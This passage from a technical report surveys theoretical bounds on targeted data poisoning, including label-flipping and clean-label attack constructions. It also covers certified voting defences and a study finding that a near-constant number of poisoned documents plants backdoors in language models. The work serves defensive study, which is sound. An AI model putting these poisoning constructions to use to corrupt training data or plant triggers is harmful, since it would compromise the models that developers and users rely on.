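For example, let η be 1% and d be 11, so there are ten light points, each with a mass of 2%. An adversary that does not know the target can make only one of them ambiguous, and a fixed classifier can keep its error to 2%, whereas an adversary that knows the target causes a 10% error. Hanneke and colleagues get a smaller constant partly because they use lighter points, with a mass of η/2, so that the adversary can usually relabel every copy of the target even in a small sample.

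The upper bound comes from partitioning and voting. Suppose the learner splits a sample of n examples into 4ηn equal parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. The adversary can alter ηn examples, so it affects at most a quarter of the parts. To make the vote wrong at x, it needs at least another quarter of the classifiers to be wrong there already. Each classifier learns from about 1/(4η) examples, and a known method for clean data has an expected error of at most d/k when it learns from k examples. That gives 4dη here. If the classifiers' average error is 4dη, then the probability that a quarter or more of them are wrong at a random point is at most four times as large, or

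16dη.

This ignores rounding. Hanneke and colleagues use 7ηn parts and a looser count, and get 42dη. With η = 0.1% and d = 10, the simplified lower and upper bounds are 0.9% and 16%, so the right constant is uncertain. The vote also usually lies outside the class. For half-spaces in d dimensions, Hanneke and colleagues describe a variant that outputs a half-space, with targeted error of order d³η.

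### Can a small fraction cause an error near 100%?

A result by Gao and colleagues seems to contradict this upper bound. They show that, for half-spaces in three dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, an adversary who corrupts any constant fraction η of the training data can drive the targeted error close to 100%. But this class has VC dimension 3, so the upper bound of Hanneke and colleagues is 126η, or 1.3% at η = 0.01%.

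In the construction, half of the points lie on a circle above the origin and are labeled +, and the other half lie on a parallel circle below the origin and are labeled −. Given a target on one circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A slightly tilted plane then fits the altered data perfectly. The same data could have arisen without corruption if the tilted plane were the true boundary. A learner whose error always approaches zero on clean data must therefore eventually learn the tilted plane and mislabel the target.

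The theorem applies only to learners whose error on clean data approaches zero as the sample grows. It does not cover the voting learner, whose error on clean data need not approach zero for a fixed η. Each of that learner's classifiers is trained on only about 1/(7η) examples, so most of them get no examples from a given region with probability much less than η, however large the whole sample is. This protects the learner from small planted exceptions but also stops it from learning small genuine ones. In general, no learner can reject the planted exceptions and still learn the genuine ones, because both can produce the same data.

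If the fraction of altered examples shrinks as the sample grows, both goals are possible. Gao and colleagues show that for any learnable class, the targeted error can approach zero when the number of altered examples, b, grows more slowly than the sample size, m. Their learner splits the sample into about √(mb) parts. With a million examples and b = 100, that means 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the adversary can affect at most 1% of the parts.

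The report has so far assumed that the class contains the true rule. Targeted attacks do more damage when it doesn't. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the smallest achievable excess error over the best classifier in the class is then of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. At η = 0.1% and d = 10, ignoring constants, √(dη) is 10%, compared with 1% for dη.

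The square root appears even with a single point whose label is + with probability p near ½. To do well on clean data, a learner must switch from predicting − to + as p rises from about ½ − √η to ½ + √η. Somewhere in that range, a change of 2η in p must change the probability of predicting + by an amount of order √η. The adversary knows the target's actual label and shifts the data so that the learner is less likely to predict it. With d equally likely points, the adversary can concentrate its changes on the target's own examples and alter a fraction dη of them.

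A deterministic learner does much worse, because a few altered examples can flip its prediction from one label to the other. Hanneke and colleagues show that an adversary with even a small budget can make any such learner err at least twice as often as the best classifier. When the label is close to a fair coin toss, the best classifier is wrong nearly half the time, so the learner's error is nearly 100%. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by drawing a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of training examples it disagrees with. A few altered examples then change the probabilities only slightly.

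### Poison with correct labels

An attacker may not need any false labels. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, study an adversary that knows the target classifier and can add any number of correctly labeled examples. These additions cannot weaken the guarantee on average error, because the clean examples are all still present and the target classifier still fits all the data. But the adversary can influence which points the learned classifier gets wrong.

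In one example, the points are numbers between 0 and 1, each classifier labels one interval + and the rest −, and the true rule labels everything −. Suppose the learner picks the longest interval that contains no − example. To make it label a point x as +, the adversary can add − examples to all the other gaps until the gap around x is the longest. This attack works on every point outside the sample, although each resulting classifier has a small average error. A learner that picks the shortest interval consistent with the data is safe, because added examples can only correct its mistakes. Both learners minimise disagreements with the data, so whether an attack succeeds can depend on how the learner breaks ties.

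For linear classifiers with two or more features, no method of choosing a classifier is safe if clean points may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. In the three-dimensional proof, the clean points are all labelled + and lie on a circle on a sphere. The adversary adds an equal number of points, all correctly labelled −, on a second circle that touches the first at x. The data would be the same if the points on the second circle were clean and the adversary had added those on the first, but the correct label for x would then be −, so the learner can only guess it. The adversary's points make up half of the final data, so this result does not conflict with the bound of order dη.

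Blum and colleagues show that if the adversary can add at most t examples, about dt/ε examples are enough for a targeted error of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes need this many. With m examples, the error is therefore about dt/m, which is the same dη as before if η = t/m. Their learner again takes a vote, this time among 10t + 1 parts.

Ordinary methods can be much more fragile. Blum and colleagues prove that even when the points are well separated, a support vector machine may need at least

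e^(n/128)/(768ε)

examples to withstand a single added point, where n is the number of features. With 1,280 features this is only about 29/ε, but with 2,560 it is about 630,000/ε.

In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues also found that classifiers that are accurate on clean data are not necessarily resistant to targeted attacks. They compared nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and two common forms of regularisation did not help. They suggest that flexible models fit individual training examples more closely, which makes it easier for an attacker to cause an error on one input.

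### A fraction or a number of examples?

The bounds measure the adversary's power as the fraction of the data it controls. Research on poisoning language models' initial training had also assumed that the adversary controls a fraction of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned data needed fell by roughly the same factor. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set.

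The low-mass argument suggests why. In a sample of n examples, a region of mass p contains about pn clean ones, and an attacker who can only add examples needs about as many wrong ones to outweigh them. If p is fixed, that number grows in proportion to n, so it is natural to measure the attack as a fraction of the data. But if the trigger never occurs in clean data, the attacker has no clean examples to outweigh, and a larger data set does not raise the number needed. The argument does not give the number of poisoned documents a neural network needs before it learns the trigger, which can only be found by experiment. The bounds are also for classifiers with two labels, so they do not directly apply to models that generate text.

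More clean data therefore protects against only some attacks. For targets drawn from the location distribution, the error is about dt/m, which falls towards zero as m grows and t stays fixed. For a trigger from outside that distribution, the bound gives no guarantee. Xiao and colleagues flipped labels to raise the average error, and the number of flips needed to reach 50% error grew with the training set. As a percentage of the training set, it stayed roughly constant for linear support vector machines and rose for those with curved boundaries.

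A very small η can also mean many corrupted examples. In a collection of a billion documents, η = 0.001% is 10,000. An assessment of poisoning risk should therefore state both the fraction and the count, and estimate how many clean examples resemble the inputs the attacker might use.

### Certified defences

A certified defence gives each prediction together with a number k, and guarantees that altering any k training examples would not have changed the prediction. Partitioning and voting provides such certificates cheaply. If each altered example affects only one part, it can change at most one vote. Hanneke and colleagues give the certificate

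k = (votes for the winner − votes against)/2 − 1,

rounded down if necessary. If 150 of 200 classifiers vote + and 50 vote −, k is 49. Changing 49 votes still leaves + ahead by 101 to 99.

The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The table is based on the error bound for clean data, with 100,000 examples and a hypothesis class of VC dimension 10. The values in the last column hold if the vote is unanimous.

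| Number of parts | Examples per part | Error bound for each classifier | Largest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0 examples |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 9 examples |
| 200 | 500 | 2% | 99 examples |
| 2,000 | 50 | 20% | 999 examples |

Covering ten times as many altered examples raises each classifier's error bound about tenfold. Even the last row covers alterations to less than 1% of the data. The majority vote may be more accurate than its members, but it cannot recover details missing from most of their training sets.

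The guarantee also depends on how the learner divides the data into parts. If it divides the data by position, an attacker who inserts one example near the start can shift all the later ones into different parts. Gao and colleagues, following Levine and Feizi, assign each example to a part by a function of its content. Replacing an example can then affect two parts, the one that held the original and the one that receives the replacement, so the certified number of replacements is about half of k.

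If the attacker cannot see the learner's random choices, a single classifier trained on a small random subset also works. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned, a random subset of 100 contains a poisoned example with probability at most 1%. This method gives no certificate, and it uses only one example in 10,000.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, a learner that always predicts − gets the largest possible certificate for every input. Hanneke and colleagues therefore bound the targeted error by the sum of the error on clean data and the probability that an attack can change the prediction.

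A certificate, unlike the bounds on average error, holds for any input, including one with a trigger that never occurs in clean data. So voting could in principle protect against backdoors, if most of the classifiers trained on clean parts ignore the trigger. To withstand 100 added documents, the learner would have to train at least 201 separate models, each on about 0.5% of the data, and run all of them on every input.
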